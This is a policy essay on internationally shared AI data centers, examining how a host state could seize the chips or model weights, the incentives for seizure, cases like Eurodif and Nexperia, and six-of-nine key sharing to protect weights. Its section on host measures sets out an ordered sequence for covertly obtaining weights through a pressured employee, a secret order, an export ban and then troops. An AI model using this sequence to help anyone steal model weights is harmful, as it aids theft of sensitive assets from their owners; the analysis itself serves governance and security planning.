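# Who can seize a shared AI data center: host states, legal immunity and the choice of a neutral location

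## What a jointly held AI data center would be, and why its location matters

A jointly held AI data center is a site for training and running AI that several states own or govern together, directly or through an organization they set up. No group of states has yet built one on the scale of the largest private sites. Since 2023, researchers and policy institutes have proposed several, usually modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, or Intelsat, the organization that owned the first global communications satellite system. Some of these proposals are meant to keep any single government from controlling very capable AI, and others are meant to give middle-sized countries a model of their own.

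The partners in such a project can divide the votes, shares and cryptographic keys however they agree, but the building stands on the territory of a state, called the host state. The host's police can enter the building, and its courts can give orders to the people who work there. A seizure occurs when the host takes control of the site, or of the chips and the model inside it, by law or by force. The other partners then have only claims against a government that already holds the assets.

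### What is in the building

A present-day AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers. Thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, and at each step the software adjusts the weights slightly so that the model's output fits the data better. For the most capable systems, this takes months and occupies a large part of a company's computing power (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The trained weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. This also needs chips, but a single copy of a model runs on a small fraction of the machines that trained it.

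Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country, while training is a large fixed cost, however many people use the model. This is the case for pooling, since ten countries can share the cost of one training run. A host state that took the weights, along with enough chips to run them, would have the finished model without paying for the training again, whereas one that took only the chips would have expensive hardware but would need to train a model from scratch.

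*CERN for AI*, a 2024 plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates the cost of 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" (modules that join two AI chips to an ordinary processor) and the facilities and staff to run them at €31.5 billion over three years. The system would draw 470 megawatts. The superchips account for €13 billion, the network between them for €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment for €6.5 billion. The rest is €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other operations.

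These proportions matter more for location than the total does. Electricity makes up less than 5 percent of the bill, so choosing a country where power costs twice as much would raise the total by less than 5 percent. Partners who preferred a host for its law or politics could probably afford the difference, provided its grid could supply enough power. More than three quarters of the money goes into equipment and buildings, which would remain in the host country if the partners fell out.

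The sums have grown since. Abecassis and colleagues, extending trends in data from the research group Epoch AI, projected the cost of the most expensive training run and the most expensive computing cluster in each year:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster (hardware only) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
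| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Only the 2025 row is based on actual systems, and the later rows may well be too low. According to the same memo, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times the projected figure. For 2030, Belfield envisaged a data center with tens of millions of H100-class chips (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the usual yardstick) that would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses. He estimated the cumulative investment at hundreds of billions of dollars.

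Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. In the October 2025 data they use, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. The United States is therefore the obvious host for any joint project that includes it, and a project without it would start with very little computing capacity.

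How many countries could host at once depends on how close together the chips have to be, because they exchange data constantly during a large training run. The plans disagree on this. The Centre for Future Generations argued that a site in every member country would slow training unacceptably, and set a limit of five campuses with very fast links between them. Abecassis and colleagues think that distributed computing is workable and that concentration brings only "marginal performance advantages." Either way, there would be fewer hosts than partners, so most partners will have their share of the project in another country.

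### Plans that put the machines in the strongest partner's territory

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the plan that deals most openly with a takeover by the host. MacAskill, a philosopher, set it out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can do essentially every economically useful task a person can, and more cheaply. He presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but it is still far more concrete than anything else on the subject.

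Nine states would found the organization. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. The organization would hire one or more AI companies to build the models and would own the results. Members would give up their own large training runs, those above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, unless the organization approved them. This last term makes the host problem worse, because the more completely the members stop training elsewhere, the more a state gains by holding the one place where training continues.

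Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent in total. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

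The second condition, the count of founders, matters more than it seems to, because companies and individuals may buy equity but get no vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5 percent, and would pass the two-thirds mark without any partner. The count of founders would then be the only check left. MacAskill includes it in his summary of the plan, but the draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the vote share.

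MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. His reasons are that this makes the plan more attractive to Washington, that American electricity is generally cheaper than that of the other likely founders, and that new supply is easier to build there than in many of them. The leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches that could shut the data centers down from outside. If technically feasible, the weights would also be encrypted and split among the founders so that only two-thirds of them acting together could decrypt the model. With nine founders, decryption would take six, so the United States would need five others.

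He proposes both the kill switches and the split weights to guard against defection by the United States, for instance if it takes "full control of the data centres after creating AGI." He therefore considers seizure by the principal host a real enough risk to design against, but still puts half the machines there because he doubts that the United States would join on other terms. Whether the safeguards would hold once a host controls the building is a technical question, separate from how much half the computing power would be worth to a host that kept it. The draft treaty sets the 50 percent share but has no clause on kill switches or splitting the weights, so a government negotiating from that text would have to add them.

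The precedent behind the plan is weaker on this point than on the others. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes but needed a further 12.5 percent from allies for important decisions, or 8.5 percent on certain matters after a 60-day delay. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent. This is an encouraging model for sharing votes. But Intelsat's main joint assets were satellites, and members had the right to own and operate their own ground stations. The United States did have practical control for a time, because an American company, COMSAT, managed the system in its early years, but no member had the satellites on its soil.

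Belfield's plan would give the host more control. He proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, like the program that developed the F-35 fighter. Its clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run their physical, digital and personnel security. He thinks a "virtual" cluster spread over several countries would be less efficient, more expensive, and harder to keep secret and monitor. Outsiders would also find it harder to be sure that no secret training run was under way. He expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who would have no formal right to decide.

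Under those terms the host has little left to seize, since it already controls the site and has the last word. The allies can protect themselves by objecting or leaving. The threat to leave gives them leverage while the United States still needs their money, chips and engineers, but much less once the cluster is built and the model is trained. Belfield acknowledges in a footnote that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, had no part in its decisions, and could not get access to the bomb after the war.

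### Neutral ground, or no answer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. It would work in a single facility, among the most secure on Earth. The host country would be outside the rivalry between the great powers, in a "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure location." They offer Singapore as an example because of its technical expertise, technocratic government, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. If one site proved too restrictive, they would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

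Those are sensible reasons to think Singapore would be acceptable to both sides and would run the place well. But they don't limit what Singapore could do with the world's only advanced AI laboratory once it was there, or what a stronger state could pressure Singapore to do. Choosing a neutral location avoids making one of the main rivals the host, but the neutral host would still have power over the laboratory.

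Abecassis and colleagues instead propose a partnership of "bridge powers," countries with real strengths in AI but without the scale to compete alone. It would leave out the United States and China and have "a few core facilities," fewer than the number of member states. They name no host country and give no procedure for choosing one, but they want the partnership to rely as little as possible on computing power located in non-member states or owned by foreign companies. They warn that a foreign provider could compromise data, tamper with a model's behavior or cut off access. They add that better hardware security might one day make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access to the machines. Both points also apply to a member state that hosts a facility, because it too would have physical access, although membership makes it less likely to misuse that access.

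The European plans choose sites based on engineering needs and where people like to live. The Centre for Future Generations would put the researchers in a lively city with good transport, and the computing campuses in separate places with space, steady low-carbon power, fast internet links and good logistics. A follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), adds a central facility for sensitive work and spreads other programs and computing hubs across Europe, partly so that more countries benefit. The initial members would be European Union and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Neither plan's site criteria cover what the host government could do to the machines.

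In an essay, Chatham House, the London policy institute, discusses a CERN-like body for AI safety research with its own data centers, but does not say where they would be. It does observe that CERN's status as an intergovernmental organization, with its legal privileges and immunities, insulates it from political pressure better than even national laboratories are insulated. That claim concerns legal status rather than location, and a frontier data center would put such protection under more strain, because governments would be much more tempted to seize it than a particle accelerator.

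### The nearest existing thing: EuroHPC

Europe already has shared supercomputers that national institutions run. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that the Union and its participating states finance together, has bought twelve so far, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*. JUPITER, the fifth most powerful in the world in the June 2026 ranking, is on a research campus in Jülich, Germany, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates it. LUMI is in Kajaani, Finland, at a site that the Finnish computing center CSC runs.

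EuroHPC separates ownership of a machine from possession of it. Under its 2021 founding regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, EuroHPC has its seat in Luxembourg but has legal personality and can own property in every member state. It owns each machine alone or jointly with participating states or private partners. The "hosting entity" that houses and operates the machine must be established in an EU member state. A country outside the EU can therefore take part and contribute, but it cannot host a machine.

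Ownership and operation are divided even more sharply for computers built for AI. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) provides that EuroHPC, which is based in Luxembourg, buys and owns these computers, while the hosting entity keeps them on its premises and runs them day to day under a hosting agreement. A host that wants to depart from the model agreement needs the board's approval. An earlier draft of such an agreement, from EuroHPC JU (2022), sets out each side's duties from the machine's purchase through its delivery, installation and operation.

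EuroHPC picks its hosts largely on competence. In a call for sites for industrial machines, EuroHPC JU (2024) listed among its criteria operating costs, experience with similar systems, the quality and security of the building, and its connections to the rest of the Union. Politics also seems to play a part, since the choice of sites for the EU's "AI Factories," the centers it is building around such machines, looks more like a division among member states than a search for the best locations. CEPS's *The EU's sovereign AI plans*, a commentary from another Brussels think tank, compares the sites with a map of European AI research and finds that the two barely overlap. The sites also don't follow cheap electricity, which in Europe means Finland and Sweden.

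The host may also end up owning the machine. A standard clause in *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples*, a page on the contract-language site Law Insider, allows EuroHPC to transfer a supercomputer to its host, sell it to someone else or decommission it, at the earliest five years after it passes its acceptance test. Both parties have to agree and the governing board has to decide. After five years, the chips are old and the machine is modest next to the leading clusters. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the cost of leading clusters grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, and at that rate the leading cluster costs about 25 times as much after five years.

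EuroHPC shows that states will pay for computers on each other's territory and let a local institution run them. It is poor evidence about the risk of seizure, because all the hosts belong to one legal order and answer to the same court in Luxembourg, and the machines mainly serve science and industry. The machines are also small by the standards of AI companies. JUPITER has 24,000 AI chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) estimates that each of the 19 planned AI Factories will have at most the equivalent of 25,000 H100s.

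The next generation will be larger, and the Union's stake in it will take a different form. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the founding regulation, and EuroHPC JU (2026) announced on January 20 that its mandate now covered "AI Gigafactories." Abecassis and colleagues expected five of these, each with more than 100,000 specialized chips. According to the summary in Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the amendment sets a majority-ownership rule for the consortia behind these sites and allows the Union to own a share of the computing time, which it would pass on to European startups. A share of computing time is a weaker kind of property than a machine, because it has value only while whoever controls the site keeps running the owner's jobs.

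## How a host state can take control, and when it has reason to

A host state can gain power over a data center long before it sends anyone into the building. Some methods give it only money or a veto, others let it stop the machines, and a few could give it a usable model. The table lists them in rough order of force. The times are estimates for a state with a working administration, and a host in a hurry could carry out several of the methods faster.

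| Measure | What the host gets | Speed | Would partners notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and taxes | Money, or a veto on expansion | Months to years | Yes, but each step looks like ordinary regulation |
| Power, water and network links | The ability to stop the site or shut out users abroad | Minutes to days | At once |
| Visas and pressure on staff | Influence over the people with passwords and keys, perhaps a copy of the weights | Days to months | They would see visa refusals, but perhaps not private threats |
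| Export ban on equipment | Chips that cannot leave the country | Days | Yes |
| Court orders | Data, changes to operations, frozen accounts or shares | Days to weeks | Not if the order is secret |
| Emergency or requisition laws | Computing time, or a veto over the operator's decisions | Days | Usually |
| Nationalization | Legal title to the site and the chips | Weeks to months, or days by decree | Yes |
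| Troops | Physical possession of everything in the building | Hours | Within minutes, if the monitoring links stay up |

Permits and taxes are hard to object to because governments use them every day. A host can delay the permit for the next building or grid connection and bargain over the delay. It can also tax electricity, which takes some of the project's value each year without changing who owns it. The host's reasons may have nothing to do with the partners. For example, some American governors are turning to new taxes on data centers' energy use to calm local opposition, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a think-tank paper on the risks of putting American AI sites abroad.

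Threatening to cut the power gives the host leverage, but actually cutting it is a poor way to take control, because the machines stop once the backup supply runs out. Cutting the network links is more selective, because the host can keep the machines running for itself and shut out only the users abroad. It also blocks any monitoring or shut-off signal that travels over the same cables.

A host state could probably get the weights most easily through the people who run the site. Administrators hold the passwords, technicians can open the racks, and most of them will live in the host country with their families. The host can refuse visas to the partners' engineers until its own citizens fill the posts, or it can pressure one employee to copy the weights. The partners would notice the visa refusals but might never learn about the copying.

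An export ban would block the partners' natural fallback, which is to take their equipment home. Brookings points out that a person can carry and smuggle an Nvidia H100, whereas the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal. Portable chips are easier for the owners to recover, but also easier for the host to move to a site of its own. With hundreds of thousands of them in the racks, the ban would take effect well before the owners could remove them all.

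Courts and ministries can also act in secret. Many governments can compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations, and Brookings warns that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which don't always fit American interests. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, for example, a minister can order a company to make technical changes if a judicial commissioner approves, and the company is forbidden to reveal the order. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had used this power to order Apple to open up encrypted cloud backups. Partners in a jointly held data center would want to know whether their operator could receive such an order, since the operator wouldn't be allowed to tell them if it did.

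Emergency laws can give a host state most of what it wants from a data center, the computing time, while the partners keep ownership. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. A host with that power over a data center could have its own jobs run first for as long as the emergency lasted. Nationalization would also give the host legal title, but international law would require it to compensate the owners, so a government that already has the computing time may decide not to nationalize.

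Troops are the fastest way to take the site, but to run the training cluster the host also needs operators who will cooperate and weights in readable form. A careful host would therefore first get a copy of the weights through an employee or a secret order, then ban exports, and only then send people to the site. That way, the partners would be alerted only after the host had the weights, which are the easiest asset to move.

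### When seizure pays

A simple inequality helps to sort out the motives. Seizure pays for the host when

*uV* + *D* > *H* + *P*

Here *V* is the value of what the host takes, *u* is the share of that value it can use, and *D* is what it gains by denying the asset to others. The host weighs these gains against *H*, the present value of remaining a trusted host, and *P*, the cost of the penalties that others impose, such as sanctions, lost supplies and damages.

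Suppose, using invented figures, that hosting is worth $1 billion a year to the country. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent income of that size is worth 1/0.05, or $20 billion, today, so *H* is $20 billion. Suppose also that the building contains chips worth $40 billion, and that the host could use only half their value because it would lack some of the software, spare parts and staff. Then *uV* is also $20 billion, and the host breaks even if there are no penalties. If the building also holds a finished model, and control of it is worth another $30 billion to the host, the left side rises to $50 billion. Seizure would then leave the host worse off only if penalties exceeded $30 billion.

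The $1 billion is plausible. In the Centre for Future Generations' plan, staff, energy and other operations cost about €2.3 billion a year. Only part of that is a net gain to the host, because the same engineers and electricity would have other uses. But *H* is the least reliable term, since it depends on how far ahead the government looks. A government that cares only about the next four years would value the same income at about $3.5 billion. If it expects the project to leave anyway, *H* is close to zero.

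A host's reason to seize the center also depends on its own share. A host that already has a right to half the computing time gains no computing time by seizing the chips if it could then use only half of them. A large shareholder, such as the United States in MacAskill's plan, would have to be motivated by exclusive control of the model and by *D*. That plan makes *D* large because members give up their own big training runs. *D* can also be defensive, since a host that suspects a partner of planning to steal or leak the weights has a reason to seize them first, even if it doesn't want the chips.

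Penalties deter a host only to the extent that it expects them to be imposed. Sanctions that would cost it $60 billion, but have only an even chance of being imposed, deter it as much as a certain loss of $30 billion. The partners may also become more hesitant to impose penalties as the model improves, since a state with a much stronger AI might withstand sanctions or retaliate, and then *P* would fall as *V* rose. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* discusses the opposite pressure, in which other countries could threaten a leading state with war, or with the loss of parts for making chips, until it gave them access to the weights. Such threats are less likely against a consortium, which would have fewer potential enemies and might contain the whole chip supply chain. But they are more likely against a host that breaks with its consortium, because its former partners still make the chips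 and have become its enemies.

The inequality leaves out what may be the host's best option, threatening seizure without carrying it out. As long as the partners give in, the host keeps *H* and avoids *P*. Brookings describes a version of this as long-term dependency: if enough of the American AI industry relied on sites abroad, the host states would have leverage in diplomatic disputes, and moving the sites would be too expensive to be a quick way out. Its paper only sets out questions for nine months of further research, so it gives no probabilities for any of this.

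### After the money is spent

The economist Raymond Vernon called the underlying problem the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay*, his 1971 book on multinational companies. Before a mining company invests, it can go to another country, so the host offers good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move the mine elsewhere, and the government knows that the ore is there and the project works. The government then asks for more, and the original bargain becomes obsolete even if both sides made it in good faith.

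A data center follows this pattern only in part. The buildings and the grid connection are as fixed as a mine, but AI chips last only three to five years, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. They regard the threat to withhold future export licenses as Washington's strongest tool for making a buyer keep its promises. A host that depends on foreign chips has to bargain again for each generation, and it has something to lose each time. The model weights weaken this protection, because a host might accept losing the next generation of chips if the model it seized were far enough ahead. The risk is therefore greatest just after a successful training run, especially if a large shipment of new chips has also arrived.

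The American deals with Gulf states in May 2025 were an early case of this bargaining at full scale, though the chips there belong to companies rather than to a group of states. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites reports that the United Arab Emirates could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies on a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The article warns that if AI became important enough, the Gulf states might freeze payments, turn to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips, while the United States could restrict licenses. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think that nationalizing existing data centers and combining them for one huge model "would not be straightforward," and they recommend dividing the chips among several companies. That advice is sound for a buyer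 of cloud services, but if a joint project were built around one large training cluster, a host that seized it would find the chips already combined.

Past counts give some idea of how often states take foreign property. In his 1980 study of forced divestment, the standard source, Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts by 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, which affected 1,535 foreign-owned firms. He estimated that this was roughly 5 percent of the foreign firms in those countries, or about 0.3 percent a year. Takings peaked in the mid-1970s and then fell steeply. Michael Minor extended the count to 1992 and found that they had almost stopped. Christopher Hajzler found a modest return between 1993 and 2006, much of it in oil and mining.

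The rate of 0.3 percent a year is a poor estimate of the risk for a shared data center. The counts cover only developing countries, which excludes the United States, Switzerland and most other likely hosts. They also record formal takings of companies but omit the less overt measures in the upper half of the table. The typical firm in the data was a factory or a bank branch, while a frontier data center is more like an oil field because it is immobile, very valuable and important to the state. Two disputes in rich European countries are better evidence than these averages.

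### Eurodif: a share of the plant but no uranium

France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden set up a company called Eurodif in the 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. Its plant was at Tricastin in southern France. When Sweden pulled out, the Shah's Iran took over its 10 percent stake. Iran held this stake indirectly, by owning 40 percent of a Franco-Iranian company, Sofidif, which owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the plant and had a right to 10 percent of the output.

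Iran was the first to back out. After the 1979 revolution, its new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear program and stopped its payments. At Eurodif's request, French courts froze the money France owed Iran on the loan, as security for Eurodif's losses. France's highest civil court held in 1984 that Iran's sovereign immunity did not necessarily protect that money, because it was tied to the commercial deal in dispute. When Iran later asked for its enriched uranium, France refused to deliver any.

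The dispute lasted until the end of 1991. France repaid $330 million in 1986 and $300 million in 1987, and the final settlement brought the total to about $1.6 billion with interest. Some French investigators and journalists have connected the dispute to the kidnapping of French citizens in Lebanon and to bombings in Paris in the mid-1980s, but the link remains contested. Iran kept its indirect shareholding throughout but never received the uranium.

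The plant was already on French territory under French management, so France only had to stop deliveries to Iran and didn't need to seize anything. Its standing as a host hardly suffered, because Italy, Belgium and Spain continued as partners. The inequality as it stands doesn't account for this: a host that excludes a single unpopular partner loses much less of *H* than one that turns on all of them. Iran's shares did have some value, because it got its money back with interest. But twelve years is several generations of AI, and a refund would be little comfort to a government that had joined a project to have the model.

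### Nexperia: how fast a trusted host can act

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority in December 2019. The Dutch minister of economic affairs gave parliament a timeline of what followed, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (Karremans, 2025). On September 18, 2025, the ministry received reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign company that Zhang controlled, and that there were advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites. The minister issued an order on September 30.

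The legal basis was the Goods Availability Act, an emergency measure that no minister had invoked since 1952, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025). Yicai Global reported in *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* that the order forbade Nexperia and its 30 entities around the world to change their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year. The state gained a veto over such changes, but it took no shares and production continued. In a letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette, the minister argued that without the veto Nexperia's European chip production would soon have left Europe. In terms of the inequality, the government acted almost entirely for *D*, to keep an asset from going elsewhere.

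A court, rather than the ministry, removed the owner from control. On October 1 several Nexperia directors petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. The next day the chamber provisionally suspended Zhang and the shareholder's power to make decisions. After a hearing on October 6 and 7, it put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The Government of the Netherlands insists that this case was completely separate from its order. That may be so, but either way Wingtech had lost control of Nexperia about a week after the order.

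China responded on October 4 by imposing export controls on Nexperia's Chinese plants, which do much of the company's final assembly. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Republic (2026). On November 1 the United States and China announced arrangements to resume the exports, and on November 19, 50 days after issuing the order, the minister suspended it. The government has not revoked the order, according to the law firm Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

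The penalty worked quickly on the ministry, but it did not return the company to Wingtech. Nexperia (2026) announced that the Enterprise Chamber had ordered a full investigation on February 11, 2026, and that the October measures remained in force. An advocate-general, who gives independent advice to the Dutch Supreme Court, has since recommended that five of the chamber's rulings stand, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*. Where courts are independent, ministers can't trade away a judgment in a diplomatic deal as they can a ministerial order, so the independence that makes a host trustworthy also makes some of its measures harder to reverse.

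Both sides have since gone to court wherever they expect a friendly hearing:

- Wingtech claims more than $8 billion from the Dutch state, though lawyers doubt that it would recover the full sum, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. It has reportedly given notice of arbitration under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* notes.
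- In China, a court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets of Nexperia and the Dutch equipment maker ITEC, as reported in China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026).
- In the Netherlands, Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Nexperia's own Chinese arm and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

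In its latest ruling, on November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in a Chinese lawsuit, one of which is for all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the Dutch investigation goes ahead, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech must also let the court-appointed officials look for investors, who might take a minority or a majority stake. It could be fined up to €300 million if it disobeys. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

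Meanwhile, the company has split. The officials said publicly that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. The court found that the split had severely disrupted the production chain, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. Each side has ended up with roughly the assets on its own territory. If a dispute over a single-site data center followed the same pattern, the host would end up with the whole facility.

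The case is an imperfect comparison, because Wingtech is a company and the Dutch government had evidence of misconduct by its chief executive. But the Netherlands is the kind of country that partners would choose for its reliable law, and it took control within twelve days using a statute that had been idle for 73 years. A host's clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, since the host may simply not have had a strong enough reason to intervene.

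### Whether foreign shareholders would hold a host back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed an ownership model that would make seizure politically harder. Under this model, called open global investment, one or more publicly traded companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. Expropriation would then cost influential people money, including politicians' supporters and pension savers in the host country. Foreign governments with shares would have a reason to defend the company and somewhat less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The model also relies on property and company law that courts have applied for generations, whereas a new international body would have no such record.

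Wide shareholding raises *P* in the inequality, partly from inside the host country, where sanctions have little reach. Bostrom doesn't think shares would be enough, so the proposal adds public pledges and treaties against confiscation, data centers in several countries, and possibly a remote shut-off that a group of foreign governments could trigger together. Bostrom also concedes that an AGI company might be easier to nationalize than an arms manufacturer, because it would make enormous profits, employ few people and perhaps be blamed for mass unemployment.

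A share is a right under the host's law, so in a dispute its owner has to ask the host's courts to enforce it. Wingtech still owns its Nexperia shares but can't vote them. A host could also split the shareholders by paying its own citizens a fair price and foreigners much less. That would satisfy the citizens, whose opposition was supposed to protect the other shareholders. Foreign shareholders would then depend on their own governments to retaliate, as Wingtech depended on China's, and small countries have no equivalent of China's export controls. A treaty giving the project immunity would take some of these disputes away from the host's courts, if the host respected it.

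Courts sometimes stop a seizure. In April 1952 President Truman took control of most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and 55 days after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no power to do it. The owners got their mills back in working order. This precedent supports Bostrom's argument as it applies to physical property, and chips might be returned in the same way. It gives less support in the case of the weights, because a government that had them for 55 days could return the building, the chips and the original file and still have a copy.

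## What shared keys and remote shut-off can do once the host holds the building

A model's weights are a file, so the partners can encrypt them, and a host that seizes the building then has disks it can't read. Encryption protects the weights while they are stored on those disks or sent between machines or sites. It doesn't protect them while the model runs, because the chips have to multiply the weights with a user's text, and without expensive and unusual techniques they can only do that with unencrypted numbers. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that encryption "does nothing for data in use."

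A busy model is in use nearly all the time, so a host that waits for the right moment will find readable weights somewhere in the building. The partners can try to shield the weights inside the chips or to stop the chips from working.

### Splitting the key six ways out of nine

Stored weights are the easy part to protect. The weights of a very large model fill terabytes, but the operator can encrypt the whole file with one 256-bit key, short enough to print on a single line. The partners then only need to divide the key. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, describes a threshold scheme as one in which several parties, each holding a share of the secret key, jointly carry out an operation such as decryption or signing.

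MacAskill's plan for nine founding states requires two-thirds of them to agree before anyone can decrypt the model, but it doesn't specify a method. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line but one doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7, and a computer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives one person the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line, follow it back to *x* = 0 and read off the 7. One person alone can't find the secret, because a line through a single point could lead back to any number.

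To require six people instead of two, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the general rule that a polynomial of degree *t* needs *t* + 1 shares. A scheme that requires six of nine shares works as follows.

1. A computer picks the key *s* and five other random numbers, and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sup>3</sup> + *a*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sup>4</sup> + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>.
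2. It works out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(9), and sends one of these values to each founder. Then it erases the key and the five random numbers.
3. To decrypt the weights, any six founders pool their values. Six points fix the curve, and the curve at *x* = 0 gives back *s*.
4. Five founders who pool their values learn nothing, because for every possible key there is exactly one such curve through their five points. A faster computer doesn't help them.

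Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps the values from leaking hints about their size.

There are 84 different groups of six that could decrypt the model, and the founders can lose three shares without losing the weights. Under the membership in MacAskill's plan, the Five Eyes countries have five shares between them, so they would need another from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Those four countries can block a decryption, but only if all four refuse.

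The scheme could expose the key at two points. If the computer in the first step is in the host's building, the host might copy the key before the computer erases it. And when six founders pool their shares, whoever combines them has the whole key. Existing cryptographic methods address both problems. The founders can generate the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place, and each can do part of the decryption with its own share and send only the result. NIST is collecting reference versions of such methods. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) came out in January, and research teams were still giving NIST preview talks in September and October 2026. Shamir's method is old and its secrecy is mathematically proven, but a project that wanted official reference versions of the methods used with it would have to wait.

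If a host seized the site while the weights were only in storage, six-of-nine key sharing would prevent it from unlocking them, unless enough partners gave in to pressure to make up six. This protection covers backups, retired models and copies in transit.

### The running model

Once six founders have released the key and the machines have loaded the model, the key shares are not needed again until the next restart, so a host that wanted the weights would keep the power on.

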